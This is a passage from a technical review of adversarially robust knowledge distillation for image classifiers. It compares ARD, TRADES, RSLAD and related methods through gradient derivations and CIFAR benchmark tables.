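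A very confident teacher provides little of this benefit. If T(x) is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the gradient in the example is (−0.598, 0.499, 0.099), almost the same as with a hard label. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) prove for a simplified two-class network that the two gradients differ negligibly when the teacher is confident enough.

At ARD's usual temperature of 30, the gradient in the original example is about (−0.23, 0.27, −0.04), including the factor τ². The third logit now has a small gradient, although teacher and student give the third class the same probability, because distillation at high temperature amounts to matching logits after subtracting their mean, as Hinton and colleagues showed. The overall size of the gradient is similar, which fits ARD's low sensitivity to temperature. At five settings from 1 to 50, the student's robust accuracy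 stayed between 48.77% and 50.42%, with no clear trend.

### How robust are the students?

Goldblum and colleagues compared ARD with adversarial training of the same small network. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and ARD used the teacher listed for each dataset.

| Dataset | Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 teacher, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
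| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, ARD with α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 teacher, adversarial training | 59.90% | 28.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, adversarial training | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, ARD with α = 0.93 | 55.47% | 27.64% |

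The student keeps 89% of its teacher's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. With clean-image distillation from the same two teachers, MobileNetV2 reached a robust accuracy of only 21.69% on CIFAR-10 and 1.30% on CIFAR-100.

Stronger versions of PGD barely change the CIFAR-10 result. With 1,000 steps, the ARD student scored 49.98% and the adversarially trained network 46.51%. With 20 steps from each of 100 random starting points, they scored 50.30% and 46.79%.

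Zi and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same TRADES teacher and added AutoAttack, under which the teacher scores 53.08%. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at the best checkpoint. The PGD column uses the attack settings from the TRADES paper.

| Student | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial training | 82.48% | 51.74% | 46.32% |
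| MobileNetV2 | TRADES | 80.57% | 52.36% | 47.17% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD | 83.20% | 52.87% | 48.34% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 83.38% | 51.11% | 45.83% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.93% | 53.68% | 49.23% |
| ResNet-18 | ARD | 83.93% | 54.20% | 49.19% |

ARD's lead over adversarial training for MobileNetV2 under PGD shrinks from 3.5 points in the original paper to 1.1, mainly because the adversarially trained network is much better than the original one. Under AutoAttack, the lead is 2.0 points. For ResNet-18, ARD and TRADES are equally robust under AutoAttack, but ARD's clean accuracy is two points higher.

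As with clean-image distillation, adding hard labels trades robustness for clean accuracy, though less steeply. Robust accuracy falls from 50.42% at α = 1 to 46.28% at 0.95, 41.16% at 0.90 and 25.18% at 0.70. These weights probably understate the influence of the hard labels. In the notes to their code, Zi and colleagues warn that PyTorch, the library ARD's public code uses, by default also divides the KL sum by the number of classes. If the published experiments used that default, an α of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 gives the soft-label term a weight of 0.095 and the hard-label term 0.05, so hard labels make up about a third of the total weight instead of 5%. On CIFAR-100, with α = 0.93, they make up almost nine tenths. The same caution applies to the weights in the clean-image experiments.

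### Students that beat their teachers

Some ARD students are more robust than their teachers, even with the same architecture. Each pair of figures in the table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, then under PGD-20. Both teachers were adversarially trained.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 79.49% / 51.21% |
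| ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 79.47% / 50.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.50% / 46.90% | MobileNetV2 | 81.22% / 47.95% |

The student could in principle exceed the teacher's robust accuracy, because its target is the teacher's output on the clean image. If the student reproduced this output everywhere in the ball around each test image, it would be right under attack whenever the teacher is right on the clean image. With the ResNet-18 teacher, the student's robust accuracy would then be 76.54%, which is the teacher's clean accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy is far lower because its output changes under attack.

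Much of the student's robustness also comes from training on attacked images, regardless of the teacher. A MobileNetV2 student trained with ARD reached 44.61% robust accuracy even when its teacher was a normally trained ResNet-18 with no robustness.

This explains how a student can beat its teacher, but the ResNet-18 student also beat ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture by almost seven points. Most of that gap probably arose because the teacher was poorly trained. At 44.46%, the ResNet-18 teacher was less robust than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many parameters. Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% with a variant of ResNet-18 by stopping training early, and Zi and colleagues reached 51.11%. The student's 51.21% is therefore about what good adversarial training achieves without a teacher.

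Robust overfitting may have weakened the teacher in the ARD experiment, since the teacher's learning rate dropped at the same two points as in the run that Rice and colleagues used to demonstrate the problem. But overfitting does not explain the teacher's low clean accuracy of 76.54%. The ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained lost robustness after its best checkpoint while its clean accuracy rose from 83.38% to 84.44%. The ARD teacher's training was probably weak in some other way as well.

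The student may also gain because soft labels reduce its overfitting. In the comparison by Zi and colleagues, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.2 points from the best checkpoint to the last with adversarial training, and by 0.3 points with ARD. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, also reduced robust overfitting by using distillation to smooth the logits and by averaging the weights.

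Whether distillation reduces overfitting depends on the teacher. When Lee and Chung distilled a network into another of the same architecture, a teacher from the best checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, but an overfitted teacher from the last checkpoint increased it. They also ran ARD with two robust teachers from outside their own experiments. One made low-confidence predictions on the training images that are hardest to learn, and its student finished at 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other made predictions with almost full confidence on the same images, and its student finished at 40.07%, after losing eight points of robust accuracy from its peak.

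A student can still outperform its teacher when the teacher is strong. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) used a related method, adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), whose target mixes the hard label with the teacher's output on the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 teacher scored 58.18% under AutoAttack, and a student with the same architecture and training recipe scored 61.23%. For ResNet-18, AKD raised robust accuracy only from 46.99% to 47.66%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The ResNet-18 gain was larger on CIFAR-100, from 19.67% to 24.61%.

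Overfitting cannot fully explain these gains. Stopping the teacher early helped the ResNet-18 students, as expected if an overfitted teacher were the problem. But with the WideResNet, which was trained with extra generated images and heavy data augmentation, stopping the teacher early lowered the student's robust accuracy from 60.55% to 59.97% when the target contained no hard label. This student still beat its teacher.

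The same thing happens in ordinary distillation, without attacks. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found that students with the same architecture as their teachers made fewer errors than the teachers on both CIFAR datasets. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) explains such gains as regularisation, in which the teacher softens the hard label by a different amount for each image. Maroto and colleagues observed a similar adjustment under attack. Their student gave the correct class a higher probability than the teacher did on hard images and a slightly lower one on very easy images.

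### Fast-ARD and the cost of the attack

Training MobileNetV2 with ARD took 41.06 hours, about as long as adversarial training and eight times as long as clean-image distillation on the same graphics card. Almost all the extra time goes into the ten attack steps for each batch.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested a faster version, Fast-ARD, which adapts an existing shortcut called free adversarial training. A backward pass through a network can produce gradients for the pixels as well as the weights, so the method uses both:

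1. Load a batch, together with the perturbation left over from the previous step.
2. Compute the gradients for the pixels and the weights.
3. Move the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the ball.
4. Update the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m updates, then load the next batch.

The number of passes through the data falls from 200 to 200/m so that the total number of weight updates stays the same. The printed algorithm changes the pixels to raise the cross-entropy but updates the weights with the ARD loss, which would strictly require two backward passes. The accompanying text describes one backward pass shared by both steps, and the measured training time is consistent with that.

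The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2 and, where there is a teacher, the TRADES WideResNet.

| Training method | Hours | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD, ten attack steps | 41.06 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 5.15 | 83.51% | 37.07% |
| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | 5.10 | 76.38% | 36.85% |
| Free adversarial training, m = 4 | not reported | 82.63% | 23.13% |
| Free adversarial training, m = 8 | not reported | 72.30% | 27.96% |
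| Clean-image distillation | 5.13 | 85.60% | 21.69% |

Fast-ARD takes as long as clean-image distillation and gives the student 15 points more robust accuracy, but that is still 13 points below full ARD. It takes only one attack step between weight updates, so the student trains against weaker adversarial examples. Raising m from 4 to 8 lowers clean accuracy by seven points and does not improve robustness.

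A less drastic way to save time is to run fewer attack steps. With six steps instead of ten, ARD's clean accuracy rose from 82.63% to 83.38% and its robust accuracy fell from 50.42% to 48.35%. With four, the figures were 84.28% and 46.49%, close to the result of lowering α to 0.95. When clean accuracy matters more, Goldblum and colleagues recommend cutting attack steps rather than lowering α, because that also shortens training.

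Training with later single-step attacks loses much less robustness than Fast-ARD did. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-28-10 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD scored 51.36% under AutoAttack when trained with the usual multi-step attack and 48.30% when trained with a single large step from a random start, which took 42 seconds per pass through the data on a newer graphics card. Adding a penalty that keeps the loss closer to linear around each image raised the single-step result to 48.69% but doubled the time to 85 seconds. Their own method, which also aligns how much the two networks' features and predictions vary, fell from 53.78% with the multi-step attack to 50.58% with the plain single-step attack, which took 50 seconds per pass.

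## The KL term in TRADES as distillation from the network itself

In ARD, the target for an attacked image is the teacher's output on the clean version. TRADES uses the network's own output on the clean image instead, so it looks like distillation without a separate teacher. This comparison is exact during the attack, but not when the weights change.

### One formula, three training methods

The KL divergence splits into two parts:

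KL(T(x) || S(x')) = −Σ_i T_i(x) · log S_i(x') − H(T(x))

The first part is the cross-entropy of the student's attacked output with the teacher's soft label. The second part subtracts H(T(x)), the entropy of the teacher's output, which does not affect the student's gradient if the teacher is fixed. The training method then depends on what takes the place of T(x):

- A separate robust network gives ARD's distillation term, here at a temperature of 1.
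- The hard label y has zero entropy, so the loss becomes −log S_y(x'), which is the loss of standard adversarial training.
- A frozen copy of the student, taken just before the update, gives KL(S(x) || S(x')), which is the KL term in TRADES.

During the inner maximisation, TRADES is identical to distillation from a frozen copy of the network. The attack changes only the pixels of x', so S(x) stays fixed and acts as an ordinary soft label. Unlike with a separate teacher, the target and prediction are equal at x' = x. The KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero, so the attack needs a small random perturbation to start.

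Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, used the same rewriting to compare TRADES with adversarial training. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, with S(x) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and S(x') = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The adversarial training loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. The TRADES loss with β = 1 is −log 0.6 plus a KL term of 0.09, or 0.60. For two classes, they prove that TRADES with β = 1 never has a larger loss than adversarial training, as long as the attacked image is harder to classify than the clean one. They argue that this makes TRADES easier to optimise and allows a larger β. In their experiments, however, robustness stopped rising once β exceeded 9, while clean accuracy kept falling.

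### A common view of six losses

Zi and colleagues arranged six methods by their student and teacher. Cross-entropy with a hard label is also a KL divergence, so the target alone describes most of each loss. In the table, S is the network being trained, even in methods without a separate teacher.

| Method | Target for S(x) | Target for S(x') | Target in the attack | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
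| Adversarial training | none | y | y | none |
| TRADES | y | S(x) | S(x) | the network itself |
| MART | none | y and S(x) | y | the network itself |
| ARD | y | T(x) | y | separate |
| IAD | none | T(x) and S(x) | y | separate, and the student itself |
| RSLAD | T(x) | T(x) | T(x) | separate |

MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, has this loss:

BCE(S(x'), y) + λ · (1 − S_y(x)) · KL(S(x) || S(x'))

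BCE is a boosted cross-entropy, which also penalises the probability of the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − S_y(x) gives the self-distillation term more weight on images whose correct class has a low probability even when they are clean. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) mixes the KL terms of ARD and TRADES, and relies more on the student's own output when the teacher gives the correct class a low probability on x'.

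Zi and colleagues argue that robustness rises from adversarial training, which uses no distillation, to TRADES and MART, which use self-distillation, to ARD, which uses full distillation. Their AutoAttack results support this for MobileNetV2 but not for ResNet-18, where TRADES and ARD tie at the best checkpoint and TRADES leads by 49.27% to 48.90% at the last. They did not test MART. Wu, Gao and colleagues warn that methods like MART, which give some examples less weight, do well against PGD but tend to do poorly against AutoAttack.

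*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) reports a similar comparison with ResNet-18 students and WideResNet-34-10 teachers. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on three datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.12% | 18.86% | 42.46% |
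| TRADES | 47.09% | 22.02% | 50.74% |
| ARD | 49.49% | 25.74% | 48.24% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% | 26.94% | 48.41% |
| *Teacher* | 56.94% | 30.57% | 54.28% |

The methods rank in the expected order on both CIFAR datasets, but on SVHN TRADES beats both methods that use a separate teacher. The CIFAR-10 baselines are weak. Zi and colleagues obtained 49.23% with TRADES on the same architecture, and Wu, Wang and Chen obtained 50.10%, which is higher than ARD's score in the table. A well-tuned TRADES network can therefore match ARD on CIFAR-10 without a separate teacher, but RSLAD still scores higher.

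### In TRADES the target moves too

A teacher's weights never change in ARD, but the target in TRADES is an output of the network that is learning. The KL term therefore has two gradients. In the example above, the gradient with respect to the attacked logits is the same as in distillation:

S(x') − S(x) = (−0.2, 0.2, 0)

The gradient with respect to clean logit j is

S_j(x) · [log(S_j(x) / S_j(x')) − KL(S(x) || S(x'))]

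which comes to about (0.19, −0.18, −0.01). A descent step subtracts this, so it lowers the clean logit of the correct class and pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one.

Subtracting each gradient from its logits raises the attacked probability of the correct class from 0.40 to 0.49, as it would with a frozen target, but lowers the clean probability from 0.60 to 0.52. The KL term drops from 0.09 to less than 0.003, compared with 0.028 for a frozen target. TRADES achieves this larger drop in part by making the clean prediction worse.

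The hard-label term pushes the other way. Its gradient on the clean logits is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which outweighs the KL gradient at β = 1. At the usual β = 6, the total is about (0.74, −0.78, 0.05), which lowers the correct class's logit. The effect is weaker in a real update, because both outputs depend on the same weights and the strong push to correct the attacked prediction usually helps the clean one too. Still, the KL term's effect on the clean logits is a plausible reason that clean accuracy falls as β rises.

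Blocking the gradient through S(x) makes each update exactly a step of distillation from a frozen copy of the network. However, the copy changes at the next step and never contains information that the student lacks.

For the same reason, the KL term cannot teach the network to classify. A network that gives every class a probability of one third on every image has a KL term of zero, and so does a network that always predicts "cat". In ARD, a teacher output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would give a student with uniform outputs a loss of about 0.30. ARD can therefore drop the hard labels by setting α = 1, while TRADES needs another source of information about the classes.

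That source doesn't have to be hard labels. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, kept the self-distillation and replaced the labels with a frozen teacher that had trained only on clean images. Their better variant compares logits directly. With z for the student's logits, v for the teacher's and MSE for mean squared error, the loss is

β · [MSE(z(x), v(x)) + MSE(z(x'), v(x))] + MSE(z(x), z(x'))

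The last term replaces the KL divergence of TRADES. β sets the teacher's weight in this loss, so raising β favours clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.05 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 81.12% to 87.71% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.90% to 48.97%.

With β = 0.2, a ResNet-18 reached 86.33% clean accuracy and 50.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 62.25% and 24.20%, compared with 57.23% and 23.83%. Most of the gain is in clean accuracy, as one might expect from a teacher that scores 95.11% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

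### Splitting the KL gradient

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give a formula that separates the two gradients. They prove that the KL loss has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses, which they call the decoupled KL loss:

¼ · Σ_jk w_jk · (m_jk − n_jk)² + CE(S(x'), S(x))

Here m_jk is the difference between the logits of classes j and k on the clean image, and n_jk is the same difference on the attacked image. The weight w_jk is S_j(x) · S_k(x). The formula treats the weights, the n_jk and the soft label S(x) in the cross-entropy as constants, so the squared error changes only the clean logits and the cross-entropy changes only the attacked ones.

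In the example, the first two classes differ by 0.69 in clean logits and by −0.22 in attacked logits, a gap of about 0.92. Their weight is 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18, so this pair contributes 0.18 · 0.92, about 0.165, to the gradient for the first class. The pair formed by the first and third classes adds 0.024, which gives the 0.19 found above.

In distillation, the teacher's output replaces S(x). The teacher is frozen, so the squared error has no effect and only the cross-entropy trains the student. Compared with distillation from a frozen copy of the network, TRADES therefore adds only the squared-error part.

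Cui and colleagues change the loss to help both adversarial training and distillation. They let gradients from the squared error flow through n_jk as well, so it can train a student even when the teacher is frozen. With the original weights, this would nearly double the gradient on the attacked logits in the example, from (−0.2, 0.2, 0) to about (−0.39, 0.38, 0.01).

Cui and colleagues also change the weights, because the original ones become tiny when the target is confident. For a target of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the largest weight between two different classes is about 0.001, so the squared error has almost no effect. They use a smoother weight function instead. They also include information about the whole class, because a network's output on a single hard image may be wrong.

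They report record robustness on RobustBench for adversarial training, and competitive results for ordinary distillation on CIFAR, ImageNet and image-text models. The improvement in robustness looks modest. Lee and colleagues report 39.18% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 67.73% on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the 2023 version of the loss. The same architecture scored 38.83% and 67.31% with an earlier method that trains on images from diffusion models.

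### Teachers from the network's own training

Some methods fall between TRADES and ARD, using a teacher that has the student's architecture but not its current weights. Such a teacher takes less compute than a large robust network, and its targets are steadier than those in TRADES.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced robust overfitting by combining distillation with weight averaging. They trained the teachers in advance, and their published code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting*, loads two pre-trained teachers for each student. They tested the combination on five datasets and added it to PGD training, TRADES and single-step training. To rule out gradient masking, they also attacked their networks with adversarial examples made on other networks.

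One explanation for the benefit is that hard labels are partly wrong for attacked images. Dong, Liu and Shang point out in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that a perturbation can make an image more ambiguous, while adversarial training still gives it the clean image's label. If the true distribution for the attacked images gives the original class only 90% probability, labelling all of them with that class is like mislabelling 10% of them. A network that memorises such labels gets worse on new images.

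Two experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images support this account. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked the images once, with a radius of 16/255, and then used standard training on the perturbed images, with no further attacks. The network overfitted strongly. Random noise of up to 80/255, which doesn't push an image towards another class, caused no overfitting. The attack radius was twice the usual 8/255, however, so the effect may be weaker at that radius.

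They also prove that, under certain conditions, the output of an adversarially trained network approximates the true label distribution, which would make the network a good source of labels for training the next one. Their method sets the temperature and the mix of soft and hard labels automatically, much as one calibrates a network's confidence.

#### Annealing self-distillation rectification

Wu, Wang and Chen avoid training a teacher in advance. Their method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), uses a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher. After each update, the teacher's weights become

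θ_T ← 0.995 · θ_T + 0.005 · θ_S

This averages over roughly the last 200 updates, or about half a pass through CIFAR-10 at their batch size of 128. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the teacher on the clean image and soften its output with a temperature τ to get the soft label P(x).
2. Mix P(x) with the hard label y to get λ' · P(x) + (1 − λ') · y.
3. Attack the student by maximising its cross-entropy with this mixed label.
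4. Update the student to reduce the same cross-entropy on the attacked image, and then update the moving average.

The mixing weight λ' equals λ if the teacher's top class is correct. Otherwise, λ' is λ minus the gap between the teacher's top probability and its probability for the correct class, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose λ = 0.95, the first class is correct, and the teacher outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Then λ' is 0.65, and the mixed label is (0.545, 0.39, 0.065). The correct class always has the highest probability in the mixed label as long as λ is below 1.

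A moving average of a barely trained network is a poor teacher, so ADR gives it more weight as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 while τ falls from 2.5 to 2, which makes the soft labels sharper. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint and at the last.

| Dataset | Method | Without ADR, best / last | With ADR, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 48.81% / 43.19% | 50.38% / 47.18% |
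| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% / 48.17% | 51.02% / 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 24.95% / 19.66% | 26.87% / 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% / 23.78% | 26.42% / 25.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 18.06% / 15.86% | 19.46% / 18.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 17.35% / 16.40% | 19.17% / 18.86% |

ADR improves every figure, by between 0.9 and 1.9 points at the best checkpoint. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack averaged 52.60% with adversarial training and 54.91% with ADR, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. The teacher needs only one extra forward pass per batch, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 83 seconds instead of 81.

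ADR reduces robust overfitting, but adversarial training with ADR still loses 3.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between the best checkpoint and the last. A moving average of the weights cannot fully prevent this, because it gives older weights less and less influence. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) shows that the robust accuracy of averaged weights falls after the learning rate drops, as overfitted weights gradually replace the earlier ones in the average.

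If TRADES is already self-distillation, ADR should help it less than it helps adversarial training. The results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, ADR adds 1.57 points to adversarial training and 0.92 to TRADES. When TRADES also used weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights, ADR lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues suggest that ADR has little to add because TRADES already provides soft targets. But ADR raised the accuracy of the same combination from 26.54% to 27.63% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.66% to 19.48% on Tiny-ImageNet. The steadier teacher seems to add something to the TRADES term when there are more classes, possibly because similarities between classes matter more.

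Wu, Wang and Chen also compare ADR with distillation from separate teachers on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 students, they list AutoAttack accuracies of 25.65% for ARD, 25.84% for IAD, 26.70% for RSLAD and 28.50% for ADR. The ADR figure matches their run with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation added. ADR alone scored 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, but it needs no existing robust teacher.

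## Which soft labels carry robustness

ADR, ARD and TRADES all train on soft labels. The network that produced a label matters more for the student's robustness than the label's softness, which is not enough by itself. Zi and colleagues call the output of an adversarially trained network a robust soft label.

A network trained only on clean images also produces soft labels, but at a temperature of 1 they put almost all the probability on the correct class. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, takes a fixed share γ of the probability from the correct class and divides it equally among the others. With ten classes and γ = 0.2, the correct class gets 80% and every other class 2.2%, so the label for a cat gives "dog" and "truck" the same probability.

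### RSLAD

Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), the method that Zi and colleagues built on this idea, uses no hard labels. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(T(x) || S(x)) + α · KL(T(x) || S(x'))

and the attack looks for the x' that maximises KL(T(x) || S(x')). The paper's main equation prints S(x) in the attack, which would leave the attack with nothing to change, but its comparison of six losses has S(x'). The temperature is 1, because Zi and colleagues found that robust soft labels made a higher one unnecessary. As in ARD, the teacher sees only clean images.

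An attack on the KL divergence can select different images from an attack on the hard label. Suppose the teacher's output T(x) is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct. On one candidate image the student outputs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), a wrong answer, and on another it outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a right answer with far too much confidence. ARD's attack maximizes the cross-entropy with the hard label, which is 0.92 for the first image and 0.02 for the second, so it selects the first. RSLAD's attack maximizes the KL divergence, which is 0.21 for the first and 0.59 for the second, so it selects the second. RSLAD therefore trains the student to match the teacher's confidence as well as its answer throughout the ball.

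The balance between the two terms matters little once the attacked images have enough weight. In Zi and colleagues' tests, accuracy under PGD rose quickly until the terms had equal weight, then stayed close to 55.9%. The best ratio was five to one in favour of the attacked images.

The table compares RSLAD with ARD and TRADES at the best checkpoint. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The teacher for CIFAR-10 is the usual TRADES WideResNet-34-10 (53.08% under AutoAttack), and the teacher for CIFAR-100 is a larger WideResNet-70-16 (30.03%).

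| Dataset | Student | TRADES | ARD | RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81.93% / 49.23% | 83.93% / 49.19% | 83.38% / 51.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 80.57% / 47.17% | 83.20% / 48.34% | 83.40% / 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.23% / 23.94% | 60.64% / 25.65% | 57.74% / 26.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 56.20% / 24.16% | 59.83% / 25.53% | 58.97% / 26.12% |

On CIFAR-10, RSLAD beats ARD by about two points of robust accuracy, with little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gain is one point or less, and the ResNet-18 student loses almost three points of clean accuracy.

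Longer training explains part of RSLAD's lead over ARD, since RSLAD ran for 300 passes through the data and ARD for 200. With 300 passes, ARD's ResNet-18 student reached 49.70% on CIFAR-10, narrowing the gap from 2.3 points to 1.8. The extra training also made ARD and TRADES overfit more. Between the best checkpoint and the last, ARD lost 1.0 point and TRADES 1.9, while RSLAD lost 0.2.

The result does not depend on a TRADES teacher. When Zi and colleagues replaced it with a teacher that used standard adversarial training with adversarial weight perturbation, the student scored 51.62%.

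### Which part of RSLAD helps

RSLAD changes both the attack and the loss for the weight update, so Zi and colleagues also tested each change alone. All four ResNet-18 students in the table trained for 300 passes over CIFAR-10.

| Weight update | Attack | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 54.49% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.70% | 54.84% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.44% | 55.01% | 49.94% |
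| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

Zi and colleagues write that the outer part (the weight update) matters more, but their evidence is that changing the inner part (the attack) produced the more robust student. They also swap the names, calling the outer part a maximisation and the inner part a minimisation. The figures do not show which part matters more, because the new weight update helps slightly more than the new attack under PGD (0.5 points against 0.35) but less under AutoAttack (0.24 against 0.65).

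Making both changes together raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points, twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because the training attack then searches for the same kind of error that the weight update corrects.

It is less clear that the gain comes from removing hard labels, the explanation Zi and colleagues give. ARD's usual setting for CIFAR-10, α = 1, already leaves hard labels out of the weight update. If the baseline used that setting, RSLAD's update differs from ARD's only in its temperature and its extra term for clean images, and RSLAD replaced hard labels with soft ones only in the attack.

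Zi and colleagues also tested having the teacher label the attacked image, T(x'), instead of the clean one. Using T(x') everywhere lowered the ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy from 83.38% to 78.86% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.49% to 49.79%. Most of the drop came from using T(x') to generate the attacks. When T(x') was used only as the target for attacked images in the weight update, the student still reached 82.95% clean accuracy and 51.26% AutoAttack accuracy.

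### Robust, smoothed and natural labels compared

To isolate the effect of the labels, Zi and colleagues changed only the source of the soft labels in RSLAD. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is standard adversarial training, which uses hard labels and has no separate loss term for clean images. It was run for the same 300 passes.

| Labels | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
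|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Naturally trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Hard labels | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |

Smoothed labels beat hard labels by three points at both the best and last checkpoints, so Zi and colleagues' conclusion that neither smoothed nor natural labels can improve robustness is too strong for smoothed labels. Smoothed labels do not prevent robust overfitting, though, and the student loses four points to it by the end. Natural labels do about as well as hard ones, slightly worse at the best checkpoint and slightly better at the last, as one would expect of labels that put nearly all their probability on the correct class.

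But overconfidence cannot be the only problem with natural labels. Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with naturally trained teachers at a temperature of 30, which spreads the probabilities widely, and the students were still less robust than an adversarially trained network. Together with their other experiments, these runs help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the attacked inputs. The table gives MobileNetV2's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. The figure for hard labels on clean images is from Zi and colleagues.

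| Source of labels | Trained on clean images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.0% | 46.90% |
| ResNet-18, naturally trained | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10, naturally trained | not reported | 42.51% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 21.69% | 50.42% |

Most of a student's robustness comes from training on attacked inputs, even when the teacher was naturally trained. When students train on attacked inputs, a robust teacher's labels add about 3.5 points over hard labels and six to eight points over a naturally trained teacher's labels. Training on attacked inputs also makes the choice of robust teacher less important, since the two robust teachers' students differ by 16.5 points after training on clean images and by 0.2 after training on attacked ones.

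In the AutoAttack comparison by Zi and colleagues, MobileNetV2 gained 2.0 points over hard labels with ARD and 3.9 with RSLAD, so the estimate of 3.5 points is about right.

Even soft labels based on human judgement do not replace training on adversarial examples. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) reports results for networks trained on soft labels that reflect people's uncertainty about each image. Without adversarial training, these networks fell to 1% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 0% for networks trained on standard labels.

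### Why a robust teacher's probabilities might help

One explanation is that hard labels discourage a network from using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, distinguish cars and trucks from the eight other classes in CIFAR-10, but they also raise the logit for "truck" on a picture of a car. A hard label penalises any probability on "truck", while a robust teacher's label allows some. Label smoothing also allows some, but it allows the same amount for every wrong class, including "frog".

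Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on features shared between classes in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the features in the preceding layer, so each feature's contribution can be calculated directly. Wei and colleagues averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and computed how similar the averages were between classes.

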